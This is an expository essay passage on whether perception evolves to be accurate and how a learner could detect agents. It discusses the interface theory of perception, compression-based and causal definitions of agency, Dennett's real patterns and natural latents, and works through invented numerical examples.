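Suppose, with invented numbers, that people judge whether something is an agent by how much its movement looks like an animal's. On average, animals score 1, things blown by the wind score 0 and vines score −2, because vines seem not to move. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. A person with a threshold close to the Survivor's calls anything above −0.2 an agent, which includes 88% of animals, 58% of things blown by the wind and only 4% of vines.

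This person both reports agents that aren't there and misses real ones. Lowering their threshold wouldn't help much, because to report 90% of vines they would have to lower it to about −3.3, and would then mistake all but one in 2,000 wind-blown things for agents. Time-lapse film works much better, because it raises the vines' scores without changing the threshold.

People mostly miss agents that lack the cues of an animal, such as a face or movement that starts without a push. We would expect this from a detector specialised for animals and people of roughly human size and speed. A detector that was simply too ready to report agents would miss few of any kind. The laboratory results are consistent with this, since people watching for walkers in noisy displays leaned towards saying that nobody was there.

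The evidence is uneven, though. Timescale bias affects whether people attribute minds to things more than whether they notice them, and whether people are wrong about vines or livers depends on what counts as an agent. Bacteria are the clearest example of agents people overlook, but any detector that relied on human eyes would miss them. A specialised detector could also still detect animals too readily, like the person in this example, who reports more than half of the things the wind moves.

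## Does natural selection favour seeing the world as it is?

People may overlook the goals of vines and livers because noticing them did little to help human ancestors. The psychologist Donald Hoffman thinks, much more generally, that natural selection shaped all perception to be useful, and that what people perceive need not resemble the world at all. If he is right, the agents people see reflect human needs and are very weak evidence of which agents exist.

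### Icons on a screen

Hoffman developed this idea with Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash as the *interface theory of perception*, which compares perception to a computer desktop. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) point out in *Natural Selection and Veridical Perception* that icons help people use a computer although their colours, shapes and positions don't generally resemble anything in its software or hardware. The icons are useful because they hide how the computer works. Hoffman thinks that the objects people see, as well as space and time, are also icons.

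Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, dispute the theory but explain it well with an imaginary frog. The frog's eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose the frog can have only four impressions of a pool. A frog that saw accurately would use them for four levels of saltiness. But very fresh and very salty pools are equally bad for the eggs, so the frog gains nothing by telling them apart. It does better if its four impressions run from bad to good, with very fresh and very salty pools giving it the same impression.

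In this debate, perception is "veridical", or accurate, if it preserves the order of things in the world. For example, if one impression means more salt than another, every pool that gives the first must be saltier than every pool that gives the second. The frog that can't tell fresh pools from salty ones doesn't perceive accurately in this sense. In the early simulations by Hoffman's group, creatures like it drove accurate ones to extinction.

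### Fitness beats truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) turned this into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compared two kinds of creature that choose between territories in different ways. Both kinds have the same senses, and both know how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, and how much each state would help them survive and reproduce (its *fitness*).

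- A creature that follows "Truth" decides which state is most probable for each territory, looks up the fitness of that state, and picks the territory where it is highest.
- A creature that follows "Fitness-only" averages the fitness of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

The fitness function can be almost anything that is never negative, and it applies to one kind of organism, in one condition, doing one kind of thing. Prakash and colleagues expect many fitness functions to peak in the middle, since an animal with too little water dies of thirst and one with too much drowns. They add that functions that only rise or only fall are a tiny fraction of all possible functions. But fitness functions aren't drawn at random in nature, and the philosopher Cailin O'Connor objected in 2014 that they had no good reason to assume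 so little relation between the structure of the world and what is good for an animal.

The frog shows how the two strategies differ. Suppose that pools smell either faint or strong, and that there are 100 of each (the numbers are invented):

| Pool | Eggs that hatch | Faint-smelling pools | Strong-smelling pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fresh | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| About right | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Too salty | 10 | 10 | 50 |

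To the Truth frog, a faint smell means a pool that is too fresh, where 30 eggs hatch, and a strong smell means one that is too salty, where 10 hatch. It picks the faint smell. The Fitness-only frog works out the averages:

faint: 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 35

strong: 0.1 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 48

It picks the strong smell. Prakash and colleagues give a similar example with three foods worth 20, 4 and 3, in which the Truth strategy earns 5 on average and the Fitness-only strategy earns 6.6.

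Two frogs now compete for one pool of each kind, with one choosing first and the other taking what is left. If they follow different strategies, each gets its favourite, so Fitness-only earns 48 and Truth earns 35. If they follow the same strategy, both want the same pool and average 41.5 each. Against a Truth frog, Fitness-only earns 48 and Truth earns 41.5. Against a Fitness-only frog, they earn 41.5 and 35. Fitness-only does better against either opponent, so in a very large population it spreads until no Truth frogs are left.

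The same reasoning works whenever the two strategies have different favourites. If they have the same favourite, either may come out ahead. Prakash and colleagues therefore estimate how often the favourites coincide. With n possible impressions, there are n ways to agree. They divide this by the number of pairs of impressions, n(n − 1)/2, and get 2/(n − 1). Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, they conclude, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

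1 − 2/(n − 1) = (n − 3)/(n − 1)

This is zero for three impressions, one half for five and 0.98 for 101.

The estimate treats the two strategies' favourites as unrelated. That is reasonable only if the fitness of the most probable state is a poor guide to the average fitness. Prakash and colleagues let fitness change arbitrarily from one state to the next, but in real pools a little more salt usually makes only a small difference. If a frog could smell the difference between 100 levels of salt, the fitness of the most probable level behind each smell would be close to the average fitness, so both strategies would choose the same pool or two almost equally good ones. More impressions raise the bound, but they also shrink the advantage when fitness changes gradually, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh a small advantage.

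### What the Truth frog throws away

The Truth frog knows that 40% of strong-smelling pools have about the right amount of salt, but it settles on "too salty" and then ignores the 40%. The Labeller does the same with rustles. The Fitness-only frog, like the Forecaster, keeps the probabilities and weighs what is at stake.

This is the most serious objection to the theorem, because the Forecaster is the better informed of the two. If the Truth frog kept all its probabilities and averaged over them, it would make the same choices as the Fitness-only frog. So the theorem is an argument against acting on a single best guess. It can't show that accurate perception loses, because both frogs have the same sense of smell.

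Prakash and colleagues chose the single best guess because it has the highest chance of being exactly right, which seemed to them the fairest way to represent a search for truth. They also used a common framework only so that the two strategies could compete, and they don't believe that perception infers the state of an objective world. In the abstract of the published version (2021), they therefore claim only that if perception involves inferring states of the world, a creature that skips the inference does better.

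The frog in the example could learn over enough seasons that 48 eggs hatch in strong-smelling pools and 35 in faint ones, without any notion of salt. But this works only while the frog wants one thing from a pool. Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. If a meal is worth 100 in a pool that is too fresh for eggs, 20 in one that is about right and 0 in one that is too salty, its expected value is 82 in a faint-smelling pool and 18 in a strong-smelling one. A frog that had learned only the numbers for eggs would look for food in the strong-smelling pool, which is the worse choice. A frog that knew how often each smell goes with each kind of water could work out which pool is better for eggs and which for food.

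Prakash and colleagues argue that the result still holds when fitness functions change over time, because both strategies face the same function at any moment. But a Fitness-only creature can adapt to a new function only if it knows the probabilities of the states or has separately learned what each impression is worth for every goal.

Hoffman went further in a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen on the blog Leiter Reports (*More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, 2019), writing that perceptions do not truly represent even fitness. He called them "satisficing solutions", meaning that they are good enough to beat the competition. This avoids the objection that fitness is itself a fact about the world, so a creature that perceives fitness perceives something true. It also departs from the theorem, in which the winning strategy calculates expected fitness exactly.

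### Several goals and one pair of eyes

The psychologist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that an animal often needs to know how things are ordered, even when it has only one goal. For example, a frog that perceives a pool only as bad can't tell whether to move upstream or towards the sea. Hoffman and his colleagues rejected the argument, and the debate has since turned to animals with several goals.

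In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's model to see when it fails. In his version, a creature chooses among three resources. Each has a detectable value between 0 and 1, such as a banana's colour from green through yellow to black, and the creature's senses sort these values into four signals. If bananas in the middle of this range are best, the best order-preserving senses earn 0.48 on average and the best senses of any kind earn 0.67, so Hoffman is right in this case.

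Martínez then gave the creature a second source of information. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the best smell value is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, both kinds are equally common, and the beetle can see which it is facing. Senses tuned to one kind of tree score 0.40, and senses tuned to both score 0.44. Senses that preserve the order of the smell values score 0.66, because the beetle can look for low values on dark trees and high values on light ones. Accurate senses win once the two best values are more than about 0.15 apart, but the interface strategy still wins when they are closer.

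However, the comparison makes the accurate beetle look better than it should, because its rivals rank the four signals the same way on every tree and so make no use of the bark. A beetle that checked the bark and had one signal for smells near 0.2 and another for smells near 0.8 should do about as well as the accurate one, even if its other two signals were out of order. Martínez shows convincingly that a beetle shouldn't decide what is useful before it has all the information, but his argument that it must preserve the order of smells is less convincing.

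Berke and colleagues ran a fairer test by simulating creatures that could all adapt their choices to their current goal. The world has eleven levels of a resource. A creature sees each level as red or green, and these colours stay the same whatever its goal. It knows what every level is currently worth, works out whether red or green is better on average, and takes something of that colour. Creatures that gain more over 100 choices leave more offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's colour scheme, but each level's colour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. A scheme counts as accurate if all the red levels are on one side and all the green levels on the other. About 99% of the schemes in the first generation were inaccurate.

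The researchers ran each version 1,000 times for 1,500 generations and varied the number of goals, each with its own payoff curve. Accurate schemes came to dominate in only 8% of runs with one goal, much as Hoffman's group had found, but in 12% with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Few animals have 2,000 goals, but two can be enough for selection to favour accurate perception if their payoffs differ. Accurate schemes dominated in 10% of runs when the payoff curves for two goals were nearly identical, in 91% when the curves overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

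These creatures are accurate in a very limited sense. In the runs with 2,000 goals, 82% of the final creatures had split the eleven levels into the lowest five and highest six, or the lowest six and highest five, so they perceived only "low" or "high". Berke and colleagues also tested only one quantity at a time. They expect the result to hold with more, as long as a creature has many more goals than separate things it can perceive. A creature with a separate sense for every goal could tune each sense to that goal.

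The argument also requires that perception doesn't change with the perceiver's goals. If an apple looked one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who wanted to throw it, each appearance could be useful without being accurate. Berke and colleagues think perception is mostly fixed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people still see one line as longer after measuring both and finding them equal. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when researchers gave people a different explanation for wearing it. Whether goals change perception remains controversial, and Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on the answer.

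Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already written that there was "no principled reason why" many fitness functions should lead to truth, but they left the matter open until someone had built detailed models. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues changed the environment instead of the goals. In their model, a creature that picks up apparently useless information does better, up to a point, even if it takes in no more information in total than its rival.

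Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint, offers a proof. It covers any creature that uses the same perceptions for every task. Take two states of the world, v and w, and let f(v) and f(w) be what they are worth for a given task. The distance between them is the average over all tasks, weighted by how much each task matters:

σ²(v, w) = average of (f(v) − f(w))²

The creature loses something by perceiving v and w as the same if the distance between them is more than zero, and loses nothing if it is zero. So if it has enough possible impressions, its best perceptions distinguish exactly those states that differ for some task it faces. Dalla Riva calls this *ecological veridicality*. Adding a task can add distinctions worth making but can't remove any. With a single task, the frog that perceives fresh and salty pools as the same has perfect perception by this standard.

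Hoffman is right that selection doesn't favour truth for its own sake, but he is probably wrong that the perceptions it produces are hardly ever accurate, at least for animals that use the same things in many ways.

### From pools to animals

Wolves and strangers mattered to human ancestors in more ways than pools matter to a frog. A stranger could be an enemy, a mate, a trading partner or a teacher. Dalla Riva's distance gives a rough idea of what follows. Here are some invented values for three concerns:

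| | Food | Danger | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Wolf | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Vine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead root | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the three concerns matter equally, the distance between the stranger and the wolf is (4 + 25 + 100)/3 = 43. The distance between the wolf and the vine is 34, and between the vine and the dead root it is only 0.3. If all four are equally common, someone with room for only three categories should merge the vine with the root, even though a vine that grows towards a pole may be an agent and a dead root is not. Someone who cared only about food would have no reason to distinguish a stranger from a dead root.

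The many-goals argument therefore predicts that people see animals and other people fairly accurately but are careless about slow or tiny things that made little difference to them, which fits most of what they overlook. It also predicts that people's needs can change how they categorize things. For example, a gardener who relies on climbing beans for food would put a vine and a dead root in very different categories.

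Clean water and water full of cholera have very different effects, so by Dalla Riva's standard people should perceive them differently. People can't see the bacteria, but selection can act only on the senses that mutation produces, and his proof shows only that selection leads to the best perceptions mutation can reach.

The argument also applies to the rustle in the grass. Suppose the predators were also worth hunting, and a listener could hear only "animal" or "wind", with the threshold the Survivor uses for running. A hunter who threw a spear at every "animal" would throw into empty grass more than 98 times in 100, so hunting needs a higher threshold than fleeing. A listener who could hear how much a sound resembled an animal could run on weak evidence and throw only on strong evidence. A built-in bias in perception can therefore look useful when fleeing is the only goal, but, as Andersen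 argued, it would handicap hunters.

People may also have both accurate and error-prone kinds of perception. A startle serves one purpose, so selection could favour it even if it is usually a false alarm. Recognising what startled you informs every later decision, including whether to go back to sleep, so accuracy would be more useful there. The brain responds quickly to a face in a piece of toast and soon corrects the response, which would fit this division, although that experiment was not designed to test it.

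The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* shows what happens when perception serves only one goal. Males try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle, which is brown and shiny like the females. Hoffman cites them as evidence that perception needn't be true. Cohen suggested that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface and go wrong only in how it responds. Either way, the male mistakes a bottle for a mate, and Martínez points out that he has only one response to shiny brown things. An animal that also had to eat the females, flee from them and bargain with them could probably tell them from the bottles.

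The creatures in these models perceive amounts of a resource or distinguish some states of the world from others, and none of the models is specifically about detecting agents. A person could do either perfectly well while believing false things about each state. For example, a farmer can tell a storm from a calm day as reliably as a meteorologist and still think that somebody sent the storm.

The argument's clearest prediction is that people who both hunt and fear an animal will raise fewer false alarms about it than people who only fear it, when the two groups have the same sensitivity. If both groups raised equally many, a fixed bias would be the better explanation.

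## Where would a learner judged only on accuracy draw the boundaries?

A learner judged only on accuracy might come to believe, like the farmer, that somebody sends the storms, depending on what it has to be accurate about.

### Three ways to score a learner

Imagine two learners that have no predators and gain nothing by running away. Their only task is to predict the weather accurately in a valley where storms come on 10% of days. The air pressure falls on one day in five, and a storm follows on 42% of those days. On the other days the chance of a storm is 2%. (These figures are invented.) One learner ignores the pressure and the other uses it.

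An examiner could count how often each learner gives the right label, "storm" or "no storm". The chance of a storm never reaches one half, so both learners do best by saying "no storm" every day, which is right 90% of the time. The examiner could instead ask for probabilities and check whether they are calibrated. The learner that ignores the pressure says 10% every day and is calibrated, because storms come on 10% of days. The learner that uses the pressure says 42% or 2%, depending on the reading, and is also calibrated.

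To tell the two apart, the examiner can measure how well each learner compresses its observations. A learner that expects an event needs little space to record it, much as Morse code gives the commonest letter a single dot. With the best possible code, an event to which the learner gave probability p takes up

log₂(1/p) bits

Recording a storm takes 3.3 bits if the learner gave it a 10% chance and 1.25 bits if the learner gave it 42%. Averaged over all days, the learner that ignores the pressure needs 0.47 bits a day and the one that uses it needs 0.31.

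This section measures a learner's accuracy by how much it can compress its observations. Compression can be scored from the observations alone, whereas scoring labels such as "agent" and "not an agent", or probabilities attached to them, requires already knowing which things are agents, which is the question at issue. The three listeners who judged rustles in the grass took the category "predator" for granted, but this learner has to find its own categories, and it will use the idea of an agent only if that makes its record shorter. The record must include the learner's theory, because otherwise the learner could score well by memorising everything that happened and calling that a theory.

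### A god and a barometer

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of this sort. An observer watches how a system behaves and compares two ways of describing it. A device follows a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. An agent pursues a goal, and takes the best available action most of the time but sometimes slips. If the observer thinks beforehand that the two are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

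P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M_d is the same average over mechanisms. The observer can favour simple descriptions by giving each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.

Suppose that some villagers think a god wants offerings and sends more storms when they miss one. They have kept records for 100 days, and somebody has also written down what the air pressure did (the numbers are invented):

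| Days | Number | Storms |
|---|---|---|
| Offering missed | 20 | 5 |
| Offering made | 80 | 5 |
| Pressure fell | 20 | 8 |
| Pressure steady | 80 | 2 |

The first two rows and the last two group the same days differently. Suppose also that the villagers already knew these rates from earlier records, so nobody fits a theory to the days it has to explain.

At first the only rival to the god is blind chance, with a storm on 10% of days whatever anyone does. Under that mechanism, the record of storms takes 46.9 bits. If a god sends storms on 25% of days after a missed offering and on 6.25% of other days, the record takes 43.2 bits. Each bit saved doubles the probability of the record, so it is 13 times more probable with the god than without, and

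P(agent | storms) = 13 / (13 + 1) = 93%

An observer who had nothing else to go on should therefore lean strongly towards the god. Now somebody proposes that storms follow falling pressure, with a 40% chance of a storm on days when it falls and 2.5% on other days. The record then takes only 32.9 bits. If the observer divides the weight for mechanisms equally between chance and pressure, the record is about 630 times more probable under the mechanisms than under the god, and

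P(agent | storms) = 1 / (1 + 630) = 0.16%

The storms were the same in both calculations. The observer reached a different verdict because it knew of a better mechanism, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative.

The villagers could reply that the god works by lowering the pressure. This explanation makes the same predictions as the barometer, so no number of storms can count for or against it. But it takes longer to state, because the description has to include both the pressure rule and an agent behind it. If the god adds ten bits, the explanation's weight is about one in 1,000 and its probability stays at 0.2%.

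The calculation favors the god hypothesis in two ways. It starts from even odds that storms are agents, which few meteorologists would accept. It also uses a looser definition of an agent than Orseau and colleagues do. The god only sends storms at two different rates, while their agents work out which action would best serve a goal.

The researchers place a thermostat "on the knife edge". "If it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short, so the formula gives a probability near one half that the thermostat is an agent. A leopard is an easier case. When it hunts, it freezes, circles, waits behind a bush and rushes, and "it wants to catch that impala" covers all of this in a few words. Without the goal, an observer would have to list what the leopard does in each situation. The researchers make the same point about AlphaGo, a program that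 plays the board game Go. Even the part that picks moves without looking ahead is easier to describe as wanting to win than by its long list of numbers. So for this test it doesn't matter whether anything inside the system is planning.

They tried the formula on a triangle moving around a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible mechanisms were rules that picked the next move from the last move and whatever was directly in front. These are the lengths of the records, converted into bits:

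| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle still counts as an agent when it takes a poor route. It also counts as one when it switches goals partway, but only because the researchers allowed goals to change. Without that allowance, the agent description takes 133 bits, more than the device description.

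The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which compares only two descriptions. The triangle has four possible moves, so a list of 100 random moves takes 200 bits, and neither description is shorter than that. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. A learner judged on compression would reject both descriptions.

### What if its actions had different effects?

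Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it wanted to stop the water, and a film of one square chasing another raises the same problem. They add that if a system has only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress.

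They propose instead that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability

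0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and setting off to the left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would set off to the left.

The procedure for finding agents generalises this experiment:

1. Choose the variables that describe the situation and, for each one, identify the rule that sets it. For the mouse, the variables are the direction it tries, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The rules are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese.
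2. Take each pair of variables or rules in turn. Change one, hold everything except the other fixed, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them.
3. Wherever one rule responds to another, check that it does so for the sake of its effects. Make the mouse's position independent of the direction it tries, for instance. If the mouse no longer adapts to where the cheese is, it was adapting in order to get there.
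4. Find out which effect it cares about. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse responds to the placing of the cheese without any further consequence, so the cheese is the goal.
5. Call a variable a decision if its rule responds in this way, and put decisions and goals that are linked by such responses into the same agent.

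Kenton and colleagues prove that this method finds the right decisions and goals under several assumptions, mainly that agents always choose the best action, that they find out about each change, and that an experimenter can alter any rule.

Nobody can alter the weather at will, but the procedure also works as a thought experiment. Suppose a god sends storms to get offerings. The villagers could resolve never to make another offering, whatever the weather, and a god who learned of this would have no reason to keep sending storms. If storms came as often as before, they would fail the test for agency. Mountains and warm seas do affect storms, but as causes, and an agent has to respond to the effects of its actions.

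A thermostat also fails. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently if heaters worked that way, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues think that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The same reasoning applies to the male jewel beetle that tries to mate with beer bottles. If he never learns that bottles produce no offspring, he is like the thermostat, and his behavior is adapted only through natural selection.

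A leopard passes easily. If the impala at one waterhole learned to spot it, it would try somewhere else.

This test is stricter than moving a vine's pole halfway through its approach, which shows only whether the vine responds to the pole's position. To pass, the vine would also have to change how it grows if, say, someone kept turning the pot so that bending left moved it to the right.

The procedure draws a single boundary around agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot that both want what the person wants, which the procedure wrongly identifies as one agent. They hope to fix this, but for now the procedure would also count a pack of wolves hunting an elk as one agent if they all wanted the same thing. The boundaries also depend on how detailed the description is. In a common design for learning programs, one part chooses actions and another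 estimates how good they will be. The procedure finds two agents with different goals in a detailed description of such a program, but only one in a coarser description.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related problem in the causal test. Whether the test finds an agent can depend on whether the modeller has drawn the rules as separate variables, even though both diagrams represent essentially the same system. The paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of goal-directedness, measured by how well assuming a goal predicts what the system does. This brings the causal test back towards prediction, and so towards compression.

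### Could a perfect physicist do without agents?

A physicist who knew the state of every particle in a leopard and its surroundings, and could calculate what they would all do next, could predict when the leopard would leap without supposing that it wanted anything. If perfect prediction doesn't require the concept of an agent, that concept may be only a convenience for learners who can't do the calculations.

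Orseau and colleagues run into a version of this difficulty. If an observer's list of mechanisms includes every possible computer program, some of those programs compute how to reach a goal and then carry it out. The penalty for describing an agent as a mechanism then never exceeds the fixed length of such a program, however long the observer watches. They suggest also penalizing mechanisms for the time they take to run, which would count heavily against the physicist's enormous calculation.

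Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more general answer. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots that form black bars on white, with some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. The exceptions take about 73 bits if one dot in 100 is wrong and about 730 if one in four is wrong, so the pattern is real in both cases as long as the rule is short. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern.

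Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a simulated world in which cells on a grid switch on and off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other goes off. This rule predicts everything perfectly, so anyone who applies it is a perfect physicist. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. The physicist would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict its next move, while someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could work out the likely move in their head. Dennett argues that the chess player is a real pattern that the physicist has missed.

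If a learner has to predict every cell at every step in a Game of Life pattern that plays chess, the starting state and the rule are enough, and knowing about chess makes none of her predictions more accurate. In this case, treating the pattern as an agent only reduces the calculation she has to do. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more accurate than predictions from beliefs and desires, but says they usually take too much calculation to be practical.

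The concept of an agent helps much more when the learner has less to explain. Suppose the data are only the leopard's path, 1,000 steps in any of eight directions. Listing the steps takes 3,000 bits. A learner who knows that the leopard is stalking an impala might need about 1,000 bits, plus a few to state the goal. The physicist must first write down the state of more than 10^27 atoms, so her description is far too long for this purpose, even with unlimited computing power. She could do without agents only because the example assumed she knew the state of every particle, which no learner that observes the world through senses or instruments can know.

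Dennett's standard is too easy to meet, though. Listing which of the 100 days had storms takes 100 bits, and describing them using the storm god takes 43, so the god's pattern counts as real. In a sense it is, since storms did come more often after missed offerings, and a villager who bet on this would have won money. Dennett uses the same test against astrology, remarking that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them. The storm god's pattern passes this test even though the god doesn't exist. The philosopher McAllister points out in a chapter on Dennett's idea that data exhibit many patterns, which raises the question of how to tell which ones count. A learner judged on compression has to compare the patterns with each other as well as with the list, and the barometer gives a shorter description than the storm god.

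Dennett doubts that such a comparison always has a winner. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks the choice between them is a practical matter. But suppose Jones gets a third of the 900 dots wrong and Brown gets 5% wrong. Listing the exceptions takes 826 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown, so Brown's pattern is better if it takes less than 568 bits more to state than Jones's. Adding up the bits for the pattern and its exceptions settles many cases that Dennett treats as a practical matter, and leaves open only those in which the totals are nearly equal.

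Dennett also applies the idea to people. Brown and Jones agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Each is right about some things that the other gets wrong. Dennett argues that there may be no further fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs. This is an argument about mind attribution, because both are certain that Ella is an agent and neither disputes her boundary.

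### Would different learners find the same things?

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that people learn about the ordinary world by extracting real patterns from sensory input. If so, people already do roughly what a learner judged only on accuracy does. Whether the two arrive at the same categories depends on whether the world favours some categories over others. Researchers call a category that many different learners would arrive at for this reason a *natural abstraction*.

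Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. They imagine two learners who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one learner can be sure that its variable, Λ, is something the other's variable also determines. Λ has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once a learner knows Λ, neither part gives any more information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
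- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows that part.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, at least approximately. Two separate chunks of the gas give the same reading, and once someone knows the temperature, the movements of the molecules in one chunk reveal nothing about those in the other.

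A leopard in a wood works in a similar way. Let X₁ be the alarm calls of monkeys and X₂ the fresh tracks by the stream. Suppose that calls and tracks are connected only because a leopard causes both, and that either one reliably shows that a leopard is there. Another learner may have no concept of a leopard. But whatever variable it uses to explain why calls and tracks go together must carry all the information they share, and so must determine whether there is a leopard. The perfect physicist may never mention leopards either, but anyone could work out from her description of the particles whether one was in the wood.

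These conditions cannot be weakened. The other learner could use the tracks themselves as its hidden variable, since someone who already knows the tracks learns nothing more about them from the calls. The leopard's presence must therefore be clear from the tracks alone and, by the same argument, from the calls alone.

If the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows the other learner's variable may still be uncertain about Λ, but by at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. If a leopard is there half the time and each sign is right 99% of the time, each sign leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty and the limit is 0.16 bits, so the learners must nearly agree. If each sign is right only 70% of the time, the limit is 1.76 bits, which rules out nothing because uncertainty about a yes-or-no question never exceeds one bit. A rustle in the grass is closer to the 70%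 case. The theorem therefore guarantees near agreement about animals in plain view, but not about the faint signs that HADD is meant to exploit.

Change over time can help show where one thing ends and another begins. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which some features persist while the rest keep changing until they no longer carry any information about the starting state. The persistent features are a natural latent between the early state and the late one. A leopard's position in March is little help in predicting its position in June, but an observer can learn its spots and size from either sighting. A learner that links the two sightings will link them through the animal rather than through the patch of grass where it was lying.

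By the same argument, the learner would have a variable for a storm, because wind in one town and rain in the next go together when one storm causes both. It could have that variable without treating the storm as an agent.

"Agent" would be a natural category if some of a thing's behaviour reliably showed whether it pursued goals, and if pursuing goals explained what its other behaviour had in common. This seems plausible for animals, since an animal that walks round a fence to reach food will probably also follow the food if somebody moves it. It seems less plausible for other things. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm when the window is open, but not if the heater is reversed. So learners may agree closely about which animals are agents and much less about whether machines, plants and companies are.

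The mathematics assumes that the learners make the same predictions about the same observations and divide them into the same parts. A learner with other senses might not meet either condition. Natural latents also don't always exist. When they do, Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to settle on them, because they are the smallest variables that explain how the parts are connected, but this is an unproven intuition. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies had not already divided the world much as the speakers around them do. This is good evidence that humans share categories, but humans also have similar brains and a common history, so it is weaker evidence that other learners would share those categories.

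### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure whether a system is an agent without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a standard definition of agency with four conditions and claim that each condition depends on such a choice.

An agent has a boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, and an observer might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

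An agent is the source of its own actions. To decide whether a bird or the wind moves the bird's wings, an observer has to choose which causes to include. Kenton and colleagues say their method also depends on this choice. If an experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal, and the mouse will seem to want the right-hand square for its own sake.

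An agent has goals, but any behaviour fits some goal. A rock's behaviour, for example, fits the goal of rolling downhill or of making people believe it is a rock. A system with no particular goal could behave in any way.

Finally, an agent adapts. A thermostat that always responds to cold by heating changes its behavior with the temperature but never changes its rule, so it adapts only if a change in behavior is enough.

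The argument about goals is weak against a learner that has to compress. If the triangle in the maze wanted nothing, every move would be equally good, and the learner would give each of the four moves a probability of one quarter. That takes two bits a move, the same as listing the moves, so assuming this goal saves no bits. Assuming that a rock wants to seem like a rock saves none either, because the learner must already know how rocks behave to predict what it will do. Abel and colleagues leave room for this reply when they suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each one predicts. The storm god and the barometer are two such frames, and their records differ by ten bits.

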